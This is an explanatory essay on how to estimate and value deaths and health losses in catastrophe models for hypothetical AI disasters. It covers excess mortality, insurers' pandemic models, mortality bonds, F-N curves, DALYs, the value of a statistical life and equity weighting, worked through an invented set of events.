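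The method used to estimate expected deaths matters even in countries with good records. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany in 2020 and 2021. They had scaled up the deaths for 2016 to 2018 to allow for missing registrations. This made deaths appear to fall in 2019, and their fitted curve continued the fall, which lowered the expected deaths and raised the excess. With unadjusted data and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000. The two 95% intervals don't overlap, so neither included the uncertainty about which model to use.

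One team can even estimate more total deaths than another but fewer excess deaths. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, a systematic review, compares estimates for the COVID wave that followed the policy's end. One team estimated 2.7 million deaths from all causes and another estimated 2.9 million. The second team's excess was only 0.7 million, about half the first team's 1.35 million, because it had expected far more people to die without the wave.

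The world totals have moved for similar reasons. Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Lancet study that combined six models of expected deaths, had estimated 18.2 million. Its estimate for Italy was 259,000, compared with a range of 164,000 to 193,000 in *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*. The Global Burden of Disease study, a project by the same research group as the Lancet study, later raised the baseline and lowered the world total to 15.9 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*.

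Its next edition, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, gives 18.0 million deaths from Covid-19 itself for 2019 to 2023, after correcting misclassified death records. This doesn't contradict WHO's 22.1 million, which isn't limited to those deaths. An AI modeller who borrows a pandemic death toll should check whether it counts only deaths from the disease itself.

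Many countries also lack monthly national death counts. Msemburi and colleagues had them for only 100 of 194 countries, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region, and predicted the rest from other variables. Their estimate for India ranges from 3.31 million to 6.45 million excess deaths. Years after an AI disaster that mainly hit poor countries, researchers' estimates of the death toll might still differ by millions.

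The 10,000 deaths from event D, the slow harm from faulty decision systems, would be too few to detect in national totals, since one modelling choice moved the German estimate by 73,000. But investigators could find them if they knew whose cases the systems had handled. If all 10,000 deaths happened among 2 million people, 1% of whom would normally die each year, that group would have 50,000 deaths over two years instead of the expected 40,000. This 25% increase would be hard to miss, so a regulator who wants to measure deaths from events like D should require companies to keep records of who was subject to automated decisions.

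### How a life insurer's pandemic model works

Life insurers already use catastrophe models that estimate deaths from simulated disease outbreaks. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that an influenza model from AIR Worldwide, now part of Verisk, included more than 18,000 outbreaks, lasting from months to years.

For each outbreak, the model moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Sawhney's *Building a new frontier in pandemic risk modeling post COVID-19* describes the Moody's RMS version, which separates people by age because closing schools reduces contact between children much more than between pensioners. Restrictions depend on how many people are in hospital, and vaccines arrive after a delay that varies by country. Immunity also wanes, so one outbreak can return in waves and cause losses over several years.

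The model then multiplies the number of infections in each age group by the share of infected people in that group who die. If 25% of people under 65 are infected and 0.2% of those infected die, there are 0.5 excess deaths per thousand people in that group. If 20% of people aged 65 or over are infected and 4% of those infected die, there are 8 per thousand. If a fifth of the population is 65 or over, the average across both groups is 2 per thousand.

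Insurers need the figure for their own customers, who are usually younger and healthier than the general population. Suppose 5% of an insurer's customers are 65 or over, and customers of every age are 30% less likely to die from the disease than other people their age. The table compares this disease with a second one that kills the same number of people, but more of them younger adults.

| Excess deaths per thousand | Under 65 | 65 and over | Whole population | Insured customers |
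|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly kills older people | 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Harder on younger adults | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The second disease causes the insurer about two and a half times the losses of the first, although both kill the same number of people. This is why Verisk estimates mortality by age and gender in seven countries, and why RMS accounted for the underlying health of the people insured, according to a statement republished by ProgramBusiness. A government using an insurer's model would need to remove the adjustment for insured people's health. Sawhney notes that poorer groups typically had higher mortality in the Covid-19 pandemic, and many of those people have no life insurance.

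EU rules include a simple version of the same output. EIOPA's *Life-catastrophe risk sub-module* (last updated in March 2024) requires insurers using the standard formula to hold capital against an extra 1.5 deaths per thousand insured people over 12 months. An insurer with a million customers, each covered for €100,000, would need about €150 million to pay for 1,500 extra deaths, ignoring any reserves it already held for them. This requirement applies only to policies on which extra deaths cost the insurer money. It excludes most annuities, because an insurer stops paying a pension when the customer dies.

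Event C is fairly mild by this standard, since its 5 million deaths are 0.6 per thousand of the world's population, well under half the stress. Covid-19 came closer in the United States, where Msemburi and colleagues estimated 932,000 excess deaths over two years, or about 1.4 per thousand a year, though the rate among insured people was probably lower.

### Bonds that pay when many people die

Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors through a mortality bond. Investors put up money and receive interest, but lose some or all of the money if deaths rise far enough. The reinsurer Swiss Re sponsored an early $400 million mortality bond in December 2003 (Artemis, *Vita Capital Ltd*). Slides by Marshall and Edwards (2017), of the broker Willis Towers Watson, set out the usual steps: choose a mortality index, choose the level that triggers a payment, write a payment formula, and use exceedance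 curves to help set the interest rate.

Suppose a $120 million bond starts to pay when the index is 10% above normal and pays in full at 20%. At 15%, the reinsurer receives $60 million. Swiss Re's 2021 bond was also for $120 million, and Artemis' *Vita Capital VI Limited (Series 2021-1)* describes its index as weighted by age and gender across Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. The bond covered Covid-19 deaths only from 2022 onwards, but Artemis later reported that US and UK mortality that year had put it at risk.

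Most such bonds count deaths from every cause, according to Milliman's *Taming the cat*. This would be useful after an AI disaster, because the bond could pay without anyone having to prove that AI caused the deaths. But the trigger has to be high enough that a bad influenza season doesn't set it off. If event C killed people evenly around the world, US deaths would rise by only about 7% in a year, and the bond in this example would pay nothing.

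An index can also fail to reflect the insurer's own losses, as the two diseases in the table illustrate. The alternative is a bond that pays according to the insurer's actual claims. RMS (2020) modelled one, a $100 million bond for Minnesota Life, using its pandemic, terrorism and earthquake models.

### An exceedance curve for epidemics

Commercial models keep most of their curves private, but epidemiologists have published some. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and treatments changed how later epidemics ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity i, the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year, and estimated the share of epidemics that reach a given intensity:

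H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113)^(−0.71)

For large epidemics, a tenfold increase in intensity cuts the share of epidemics that reach it by only about 80%. Combined with the number of epidemics in recent years, this curve gives an estimate of about one epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza every 400 years. Around 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, the estimate is one every 91 years.

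They put the return period for an epidemic of Covid-19's intensity at 59 years, using reported deaths of about 2.5 million a year. With Msemburi and colleagues' excess deaths, about 7.4 million a year, the same curve gives roughly 120 years. The second figure is probably the fairer comparison, because neither excess deaths nor historians' death tolls for old epidemics depend on testing.

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used simulated outbreaks and reached a more worrying estimate, a 2% to 3% chance each year (once in 33 to 50 years) of an event with Covid-19's mortality. They also estimated that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Event C adds 10,000 a year to that, so it would barely change the total in a model that reported deaths from all pandemics together. An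 AI modeller should report C separately and use the natural risk for comparison.

### When the release is deliberate

A pandemic model can estimate the deaths from a deliberate or AI-assisted release, but not how often one will happen. Its frequencies come from records of natural outbreaks, while the frequency of deliberate releases depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. AI could change both within a year. Marani and colleagues let the frequency of epidemics change over time while keeping the distribution of their intensity fixed. An AI modeller could do the same, but should say that the intensities come from natural diseases and might be wrong for deliberate releases.

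Deliberate releases may also cluster. If C happens at random with a frequency of 0.002, the chance of two in one year is about 2 in a million. Suppose instead that one release makes a second in the same year 20% likely, because the people responsible are still free. The chance of two rises to 400 in a million, 200 times as high. Average deaths rise only from 10,000 a year to 12,000, so a modeller who looked only at the average would think the change was minor.

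Milliman's mortality model provides some precedent for modelling terrorist attacks worse than any on record, and it set no upper limit on the severity of an epidemic. For C, the modeller also doesn't know which age groups would suffer most, so it makes sense to run the event with several age patterns and report the range of results.

### How many deaths are too many

Safety engineers also draw exceedance curves for deaths, which they call F-N curves. F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The F-N curve for the six invented events uses the same calculation as the curve for insured losses.

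| Deaths of at least | Events that reach it | Yearly rate | One divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | B, C, D, E, F | 0.0731 | 14 years |
| 2,000 | B, C, D, F | 0.0721 | 14 years |
| 10,000 | C, D, F | 0.0521 | 19 years |
| 5 million | C, F | 0.0021 | 476 years |
| 8.2 billion | F | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

Event D accounts for most of the rate in the first three rows, which is awkward because F-N curves were designed for explosions and crashes that kill people at about the same time. Without D, the rate of events with at least 1,000 deaths falls to 0.0231 a year, or once in 43 years. A modeller should show the curve with and without D.

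Some governments have set a line that the curve should stay below. The Dutch guideline for sites such as chemical plants allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more once in 10 million years. F should be no more than 0.001 ÷ N². On a graph with logarithmic axes, this line has a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. With a slope of −1, the deadlier accident would have to be only ten times as rare, and one accident with 100 deaths would count as no worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

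Regulators disagree on how strict to be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if it was expected more often than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch formula gives a limit of once in 2.5 million years for the same number of deaths, though authorities can depart from this guideline if they give reasons.

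Neither criterion can simply be extended to AI. For 5 million deaths, the Dutch formula allows one event in 25 quadrillion years, and no developer could show that its model met such a limit. The Dutch limit is also meant for one site. If 100 chemical plants each just met the limit for 100 deaths, the country could expect such an accident once in 100,000 years. For AI, someone would have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If it applied to each model, a developer could meet it by splitting one risky system into several products. Choosing a slope is still useful, because the regulator has to state how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones.

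### Illness and injury

A death count gives no weight to people who survive with an illness or injury. It also counts the death of a 20-year-old the same as the death of an 80-year-old. Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, deal with both problems by measuring years of healthy life lost:

DALYs = deaths × years lost per death + cases × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The years lost per death come from a standard life table. Madden gives about 69 years for a death at 20 and 13 years for a death at 80.

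For event D, suppose each of the 10,000 people who die loses 20 years of life, as someone in their early seventies might. Those deaths account for 200,000 DALYs. Suppose also that 2 million people lose benefits or medical care and become anxious or depressed for two years, with a disability weight of 0.15. They lose 2 million × 0.15 × 2 = 600,000 DALYs. The total is 800,000 DALYs, and three quarters of it would be left out of a death count.

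This conclusion depends heavily on the weight. At 0.05, the illness would account for 200,000 DALYs, or half the total. The weight of 0.15 is close to the Global Burden of Disease study's weight for a mild episode of depression, but many people whose benefits stopped would be worried and angry without being ill.

In the 1990s, panels of health experts set the weights by deciding how they would trade off the health of different groups. Since its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study has mostly relied on surveys of the public. Interviewers read out short descriptions of two people with different health problems and ask which person is healthier. Researchers use thousands of these answers to estimate how far apart the conditions are in severity, then use other questions to place them on a scale from full health to death. Some weights changed a lot as a result. The weight for blindness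 fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, so the same number of blind people now counts as about a third as much harm.

Critics of DALY disability weights object that most survey respondents have never had the conditions they rate. People who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do. Defenders reply that the weights measure loss of health, not the value of anyone's life. This is a fair answer for adding up the harm from a disaster, but it doesn't resolve the problem when a government uses DALYs to choose whom to save. Saving a disabled person can then look less worthwhile than saving a non-disabled person of the same age, because it counts as saving fewer years of full health.

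Weights also can't simply be added when a person has several conditions. Weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would add up to 1.1, which is worse than death at 1. The usual solution is to multiply the fractions of health that remain, which gives a combined weight of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This matters for D, because people who depend on benefits or medical care are often ill already. If someone already has a weight of 0.4, a new condition with a weight of 0.15 adds only 0.09. The formula therefore counts the same harm as smaller in a sicker person, which some readers will find unacceptable.

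For Covid-19, the choice between counting deaths and counting years of life lost made little difference to how countries ranked. Madden ranked countries by crude excess mortality, age-adjusted mortality and years of life lost, and the rankings had correlations above 0.95. The choice could matter more for an AI event set, because those countries all faced the same disease, while different AI events could kill people of very different ages. If C's 5 million deaths were mostly among people in their eighties, about 65 million years of life would be lost, compared with 345 million if they were mostly among 20-year-olds.

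A modeller using published DALYs should also check which deaths they include. *Trends and cross-country inequities by region, sex, age in the mortality, incidence* explains that the 2021 Global Burden of Disease study included long Covid under Covid-19, but used another category for pandemic deaths that couldn't be assigned to a specific cause. The Covid-19 figure alone therefore leaves those deaths out.

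### An attack on hospitals

Suppose event B, the AI-enabled malware, causes its 2,000 deaths by disabling hospital computers. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, give some idea of what would follow.

In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched cyberattacks on US hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

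A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain others nearby. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disrupted a neighbouring hospital group. The median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of stroke alerts from 59 to 102. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied the WannaCry attack on England's health service and found fewer admissions at the affected hospitals but no increase in deaths. A short attack may cause too few deaths for this kind of study to detect.

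For B, suppose the malware disables 1,000 hospitals with 200 inpatients each. One extra death per 100 patients gives 2,000 extra deaths. This estimate may overstate deaths among inpatients, because Medicare patients are older than average. But it leaves out deaths among people who never reach a hospital. There could be many of these people, because an attack on this scale would also disable many neighbouring hospitals, which were still working in the San Diego case.

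The survivors' losses need more assumptions.

| Harm from event B | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,000 × 10 years | 20,000 |
| Postponed operations | 400,000 × 0.1 × 0.25 years | 10,000 |
| Extra disability from strokes treated late | 5,000 × 0.2 × 10 years | 10,000 |

B's total is 40,000 DALYs, half of them from deaths. D's total is 20 times as high, although D kills only five times as many people. D is also more frequent, so it averages 40,000 DALYs a year, compared with 800 for B.

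The estimate for B is least reliable for long outages, because hospitals in the Medicare study recovered within about three weeks. Staff can work from paper records for a while, but if the computers stayed down for three months, hospitals might run short of drugs and lose track of cancer patients. Multiplying the first week's deaths by 13 would give only a guess at the three-month total, and it would probably be too low.

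## Putting a money value on lives

A modeller can't add deaths or DALYs to a loss in dollars without putting a price on them. Governments usually take that price from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million:

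VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

The people in this group have put a money value only on a very small increase in their own chance of survival, not on their lives.

### Wages, surveys and official values

Many estimates of the money value of a life come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. Real jobs are never that alike, so economists use regressions to separate the extra pay for danger from the effects of education, industry and location. The method assumes that workers know the risks and could have chosen a safer job. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* adds that economists can use purchases of goods such as safer cars and bike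 helmets.

Surveys can cover risks that no job carries, but people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. A respondent might offer $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and only $120 to remove one twice as large. Those answers imply VSLs of $10 million and $6 million.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since adjusted it for prices and real incomes.

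Britain uses much lower values than the United States. HM Treasury's guide to appraising policies, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), uses the term "value of a prevented fatality" and refers analysts to the Department for Transport's regularly updated *TAG data book* (2018) for the latest estimate. The Health and Safety Executive's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a death at work at £2.264 million in 2025 prices, made up of £1.694 million in human costs and £570,000 in financial costs. The total is roughly $3 million, about a fifth of the American figure.

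Americans have higher incomes than Britons, but not five times higher, so much of the gap probably comes from the evidence each country chose. The US value is based on wage studies, while the British one goes back to a survey of 167 people that Carthy and colleagues published in 1999.

### What the EPA stopped doing

In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on some health benefits, but it did not abolish the VSL. The change came with a rule on gas turbines and similar engines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. In the rule's economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it was no longer monetising the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said it would keep quantifying emissions but would not return to dollar values until it was confident enough in its modelling.

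The analysis lists compliance costs and fuel savings in dollars and emissions in tons, but it describes illness and early death only in words, which means the EPA dropped both the estimated number of deaths and their dollar value. The EPA mainly objected that earlier analyses had given a false sense of precision, especially when they multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit. It listed the valuation of deaths among the uncertainties but did not propose a different value. Two months later, the Department of Transportation's higher value of a statistical life (VSL) took effect.

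Resources for the Future, whose economists have worked on these valuations for decades, replies that the EPA had long published ranges alongside its central estimates, and that it still reports costs in dollars even though they are uncertain too. An EPA spokesperson told Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that not monetising a health impact is different from not considering it. That's true, but it is hard to weigh deaths against dollar costs when the number of deaths isn't given. An AI modeller who did the same would report how often pathogens escaped without estimating how many people they killed. Someone who distrusts the VSL can still report the estimated deaths, with a range, without converting them to dollars.

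### What $10 million a death does to the curve

At $10 million a death, the losses in the running example look very different.

| Event | Economic loss | Value of deaths | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Defective model update | $20bn | $0 | $20bn | $2bn |
| B. AI-enabled malware | $500bn | $20bn | $520bn | $10.4bn |
| C. AI-assisted pathogen release | $5,000bn | $50,000bn | $55,000bn | $110bn |
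| D. Slow harm from faulty decision systems | $10bn | $100bn | $110bn | $5.5bn |
| E. Reversible loss of control | $1,000bn | $10bn | $1,010bn | $1.01bn |

Leaving out F, human extinction, the average annual loss rises from $23.5 billion to about $128.9 billion, and C accounts for 85% of it.

There is a little double counting here, because C's economic loss may already include output that the dead would have produced. World output per person is about $16,000 a year, so 5 million people would produce about $400 billion over five years. That is less than 1% of C's new total. The bigger uncertainty is the VSL itself. Events A to E kill an average of 10,541 people a year, so

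average annual loss = $23.5 billion + 10,541 × VSL

| VSL | Average annual loss | C's share | Losses of at least $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $23.5bn | 43% | Once in 43 years |
| $3m | $55.1bn | 73% | Once in 43 years |
| $10m | $128.9bn | 85% | Once in 14 years |
| $14.2m | $173.2bn | 88% | Once in 14 years |

The last column jumps because D reaches $100 billion only when the VSL is at least $9 million. Other parts of the curve barely change. For example, B sets the 200-year loss from a single event in every row, and valuing each death at $10 million raises that loss only from $500 billion to $520 billion.

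A modeller should therefore store deaths in their own column and apply the VSL only when producing a report. Anyone who prefers the British value can then rerun that step without changing the event set. Separate storage also makes it easy to show results for a low and a high VSL, which readers need when the choice of VSL can triple the average loss. Storing only C's $55 trillion total would hide that $50 trillion of it is lost welfare, which no one will be billed for and which doesn't belong in a forecast of GDP or government spending.

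### Revaluing 9/11 and Covid-19

The estimated cost of 9/11 includes $14 billion for loss of life, or about $4.7 million a death. That is far below the American VSL, probably because it measures lost earnings instead. In 2002, Bram, Orr and Rapaport of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the workers killed would have earned $7.8 billion over the rest of their lives. US consumer prices have risen by a little over 80% since then, so their estimate is about $14 billion in today's money.

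Lost earnings measure what a death costs the economy, so a retired person's death counts for almost nothing, however much they wanted to live. If each death on 9/11 is valued at $14.2 million instead, the deaths come to about $43 billion, as much as the property damage. The total cost of the attacks then rises from $150 billion to about $179 billion, and the ratio of knock-on losses to direct damage falls from 1.7 to 1.1. Anyone who uses that ratio to scale up an AI disaster needs to know how the original estimate valued deaths.

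The best-known valuation of the losses from Covid-19 is David Cutler and Lawrence Summers's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), which put the cost to the United States at $16.1 trillion. Lost output was $7.6 trillion of this, so a model that measured only GDP would have missed more than half. Early deaths accounted for $4.4 trillion, based on a projected 625,000 deaths valued at $7 million each. Long-term illness accounted for $2.6 trillion and poor mental health for $1.6 trillion.

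That value was low by official American standards, but most of those who died were old. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2021) valued an average US Covid-19 death under different assumptions about age. The value was $10.63 million if every death counted the same, and $4.47 million if every remaining year of life counted the same. The table applies three values to the 625,000 deaths and leaves the rest of Cutler and Summers's estimate unchanged.

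| Value per death | Where it comes from | Value of deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.47m | Robinson and colleagues, equal value per year of life | $2.8trn | $14.5trn |
| $7m | Cutler and Summers | $4.4trn | $16.1trn |
| $11.6m | US Department of Transportation, for 2020 | $7.25trn | $19.0trn |

The total also depends on the number of deaths. Cutler and Summers valued deaths at $7 million each, for a loss of $4.4 trillion. WHO's researchers later estimated 932,000 US excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, which would raise that loss to $6.5 trillion at the same value per death.

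### Paying by the year of life

The value per life-year is the VSL divided by the number of years an average person has left. If that is 40 years, a $10 million VSL gives $250,000 a year. Event C's 5 million deaths are then worth about $16 trillion if the victims are mostly in their eighties and $86 trillion if they are mostly 20. If every death is valued at the full VSL, the total is $50 trillion in both cases.

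Discounting narrows this range. The Treasury tells British analysts to discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, below the standard 3.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. At 1.5%, with the value per year recalculated to match the same VSL, the range for C is about $20 trillion to $72 trillion.

A value of $250,000 per DALY moves B and D in opposite directions.

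| Event | Deaths at $10m each | Years of life lost at $250,000 | DALYs at $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $20bn | $5bn | $10bn |
| D | $100bn | $50bn | $200bn |

These columns are alternatives. Adding the first to the third would count every death twice.

Health services often use far lower values. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. Gaining one roughly equals avoiding a DALY. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, gives £70,000 per QALY in 2020–21 prices. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, used £20,000 to £30,000 for most assessments. Avoiding D's 800,000 DALYs would be worth £56 billion at the Treasury's value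 and £16 billion to £24 billion at NICE's. NICE has to work within a health budget, so its figure is a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid D.

*Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a way to link these values, which it argues would let departments reach consistent decisions while still using their own estimation methods. Until they do, the modeller should choose one measure for the main result and show another as a check.

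Valuing lives differently by age can also be politically difficult. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives twice as much as adults'. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages.

### When the risk is no longer small

Multiplying 8.2 billion deaths by $10 million gives $82,000 trillion for F, more than 600 times the world's yearly output. No one could pay that sum, and no one has ever shown they would. The VSL comes from the small amounts people pay for small gains in safety, and they can't keep paying at the same rate once the risk is large.

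Suppose someone has $2 million to live on for the rest of their life and would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If their welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, they would give up a share 1 − e^(−5p) of that wealth to remove a risk of death p, where 5 is the VSL divided by lifetime wealth.

| Risk of death removed | Risk × $10m | What this person would pay |
|---|---|---|
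| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $97,500 |
| 1 in 10 | $1m | $787,000 |
| Certain death | $10m | $1.99m |

The VSL works well in the first two rows and badly in the last two. For the same reason, the Treasury says not to use its values in emergencies or rescues, where particular people may face a high risk of death.

The VSL is easier to defend for valuing F's yearly risk than for valuing the loss if F happens. F has a frequency of 0.0001, so it exposes each person to a 1-in-10,000 risk a year, which is small enough for the method. At a $10 million VSL, each person would pay $1,000 a year to remove that risk, or $8.2 trillion in total. But $1,000 is about 6% of average world output per person, so an American VSL fits the whole world badly. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Adding F's $8.2 trillion to the other events' $128.9 billion would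 also make the rest of the model irrelevant, so F needs its own treatment.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck used the VSL to convert a catastrophic loss of life into the fall in consumption that would reduce welfare by the same amount. For example, under the formula above, C kills 0.061% of the world's population, which is equivalent to a permanent 0.30% cut in consumption if the VSL is five times lifetime consumption. C's lost output is equivalent to a cut of only 0.07%. Martin and Pindyck estimated that avoiding major pandemics in general would be worth 10% or more of yearly consumption.

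### Many deaths at once

Under the VSL, 5 million deaths every 500 years count the same as 10,000 deaths every year. Some people think the single disaster is worse, a view known as catastrophe aversion. A disaster that size could destroy whole communities and overwhelm the institutions that survivors depend on. But the modeller can count much of that harm directly, as extra deaths or lost output, and adding a penalty for the same harm would count it twice.

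The remaining claim is that a death is worse when many others die at the same time. One objection is that each victim loses the same thing either way. Another is that the claim can conflict with fairness. In a village of 100 people, a 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person chosen in advance both amount to one expected death. Someone averse to catastrophes would prefer the certain death, but many people would prefer the 1% chance because everyone shares the risk.

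Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked people about safety on the London Underground and found no significant preference for preventing deaths in large accidents over preventing the same number in small ones. This suggests the public may not share the aversion to large accidents built into the Dutch limits for chemical plants. But the accidents they asked about were tiny compared with C, and people might answer differently about millions of deaths.

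A modeller can include the aversion by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, C's 5 million deaths count as 109 million, and the average yearly value of its deaths rises from $100 billion to about $2.2 trillion. There's no good evidence for 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.3, so this adjustment shouldn't be in the main result. Readers can already see the large disasters on the curve for deaths and apply their own aversion to them.

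### Whether to price lives at all

Some people object to putting any price on a life. They object partly because "value of a statistical life" (VSL) sounds like the amount someone would accept to be killed, which is not what it means. The Treasury argues that leaving out the value of safety would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value". A government that spends $5 million to prevent one expected death but refuses to spend $50 million to prevent another has put a value on safety, even if it doesn't publish a figure.

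A stronger objection is that richer people can pay more for safety, so their lives appear to be worth more. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysts must also show how benefits and costs fall on different populations.

Consent is a harder problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job has agreed to the risk and gets extra pay for it, but the people an AI-assisted pathogen would kill have agreed to nothing. Suppose again that releasing a model would raise C's frequency from 0.002 to 0.003 a year. Expected economic losses rise by $5 billion a year, and including the deaths at $10 million each brings the increase to $55 billion. The release then looks 11 times as costly, which should make a regulator more cautious. But if the developer could show benefits of $60 billion a year, the same calculation would favour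 release, even if all the benefits went to its customers and none to the 5,000 additional people expected to die each year. A regulator who thinks that is wrong needs a separate limit on the risk itself, whatever VSL they use.

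## Counting losses across rich and poor

Valuing every death at $10 million treats people in all countries alike, but adding up economic losses in dollars gives more weight to people in rich countries. Suppose a faulty decision system costs a million people in each of two countries a tenth of a year's income. If people earn $60,000 a year in the rich country and $3,000 in the poor one, the total losses are $6 billion and $300 million. A model that adds up dollars puts 95% of the harm in the rich country, although both groups lost the same share of their income.

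The same thing happens with property. The *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), the German Environment Agency's guide to pricing environmental damage, gives the example of houses destroyed by extreme weather. Houses are worth less in poorer countries, but losing one harms its residents at least as much, and often more because they lack insurance and government aid. Counting only insured losses shrinks the poor country's share further, to zero if nobody there has a policy.

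Damage estimates based on people's willingness to pay to avoid a harm are generally lower for poorer groups (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024). Valuing deaths this way has the same drawback.

### How an equity weight works

An equity weight is a factor that counts a dollar lost by a poorer person for more than a dollar lost by a richer one:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and at 2 it counts four times as much. The reference income is the income at which the weight is exactly 1. With a reference of $15,000, the two countries' losses become:

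| | Rich country ($60,000) | Poor country ($3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted loss | $6bn | $0.3bn |
| Weight at η = 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Weighted loss at η = 1 | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Weight at η = 1.5 | 0.125 | 11.2 |
| Weighted loss at η = 1.5 | $0.75bn | $3.4bn |

Losing a tenth of one's income counts the same at every income level when η is 1, but about 4.5 times as much in the poor country as in the rich one when η is 1.5.

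In the formulas for consumption-equivalent loss, η is the same parameter as relative risk aversion, and logarithmic utility corresponds to η = 1. Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the typical range, which is lower than Martin and Pindyck's range for risk aversion. A modeller who chose 4 for risk and reused it for equity weights would value a dollar in the poor country at 160,000 dollars in the rich one. People's caution about their own income may be a poor guide to how they would share losses with strangers, so the modeller should justify the two choices separately.

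The weights are also only accurate for small losses. If someone on $3,000 loses half their income, the $1,500 loss counts as $7,500 with a weight of 5. But each dollar lost hurts more than the one before, so the logarithm gives a larger loss of $15,000 × ln 2, or about $10,400. For losses this deep, a modeller should calculate welfare from people's incomes before and after the event.

### Weighting deaths

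Researchers often lack a VSL for a poor country and estimate one by adjusting a rich country's value for income. The income elasticity of VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If ε is the elasticity, then

VSL in poor country = VSL in rich country × (poor income ÷ rich income)^ε

With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is proportional to income, so $10 million in the rich country becomes $0.5 million in the poor one. Without weights, 20 deaths in the poor country would count as much as one in the rich country. Equity weights with η = 1 bring both values to $2.5 million, so a death counts the same in either country.

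The two deaths count equally here only because η and ε are equal. In general, a death in the poor country counts 20^(η − ε) times as much as one in the rich country, where 20 is the ratio of the rich country's income to the poor country's.

| Elasticity (ε) | η | Death in rich country | Death in poor country | Poor relative to rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2.5m | $2.5m | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | $1.25m | $5.6m | 4.5 |
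| 1.5 | 1 | $2.5m | $0.56m | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | $2.5m | $50m | 20 |

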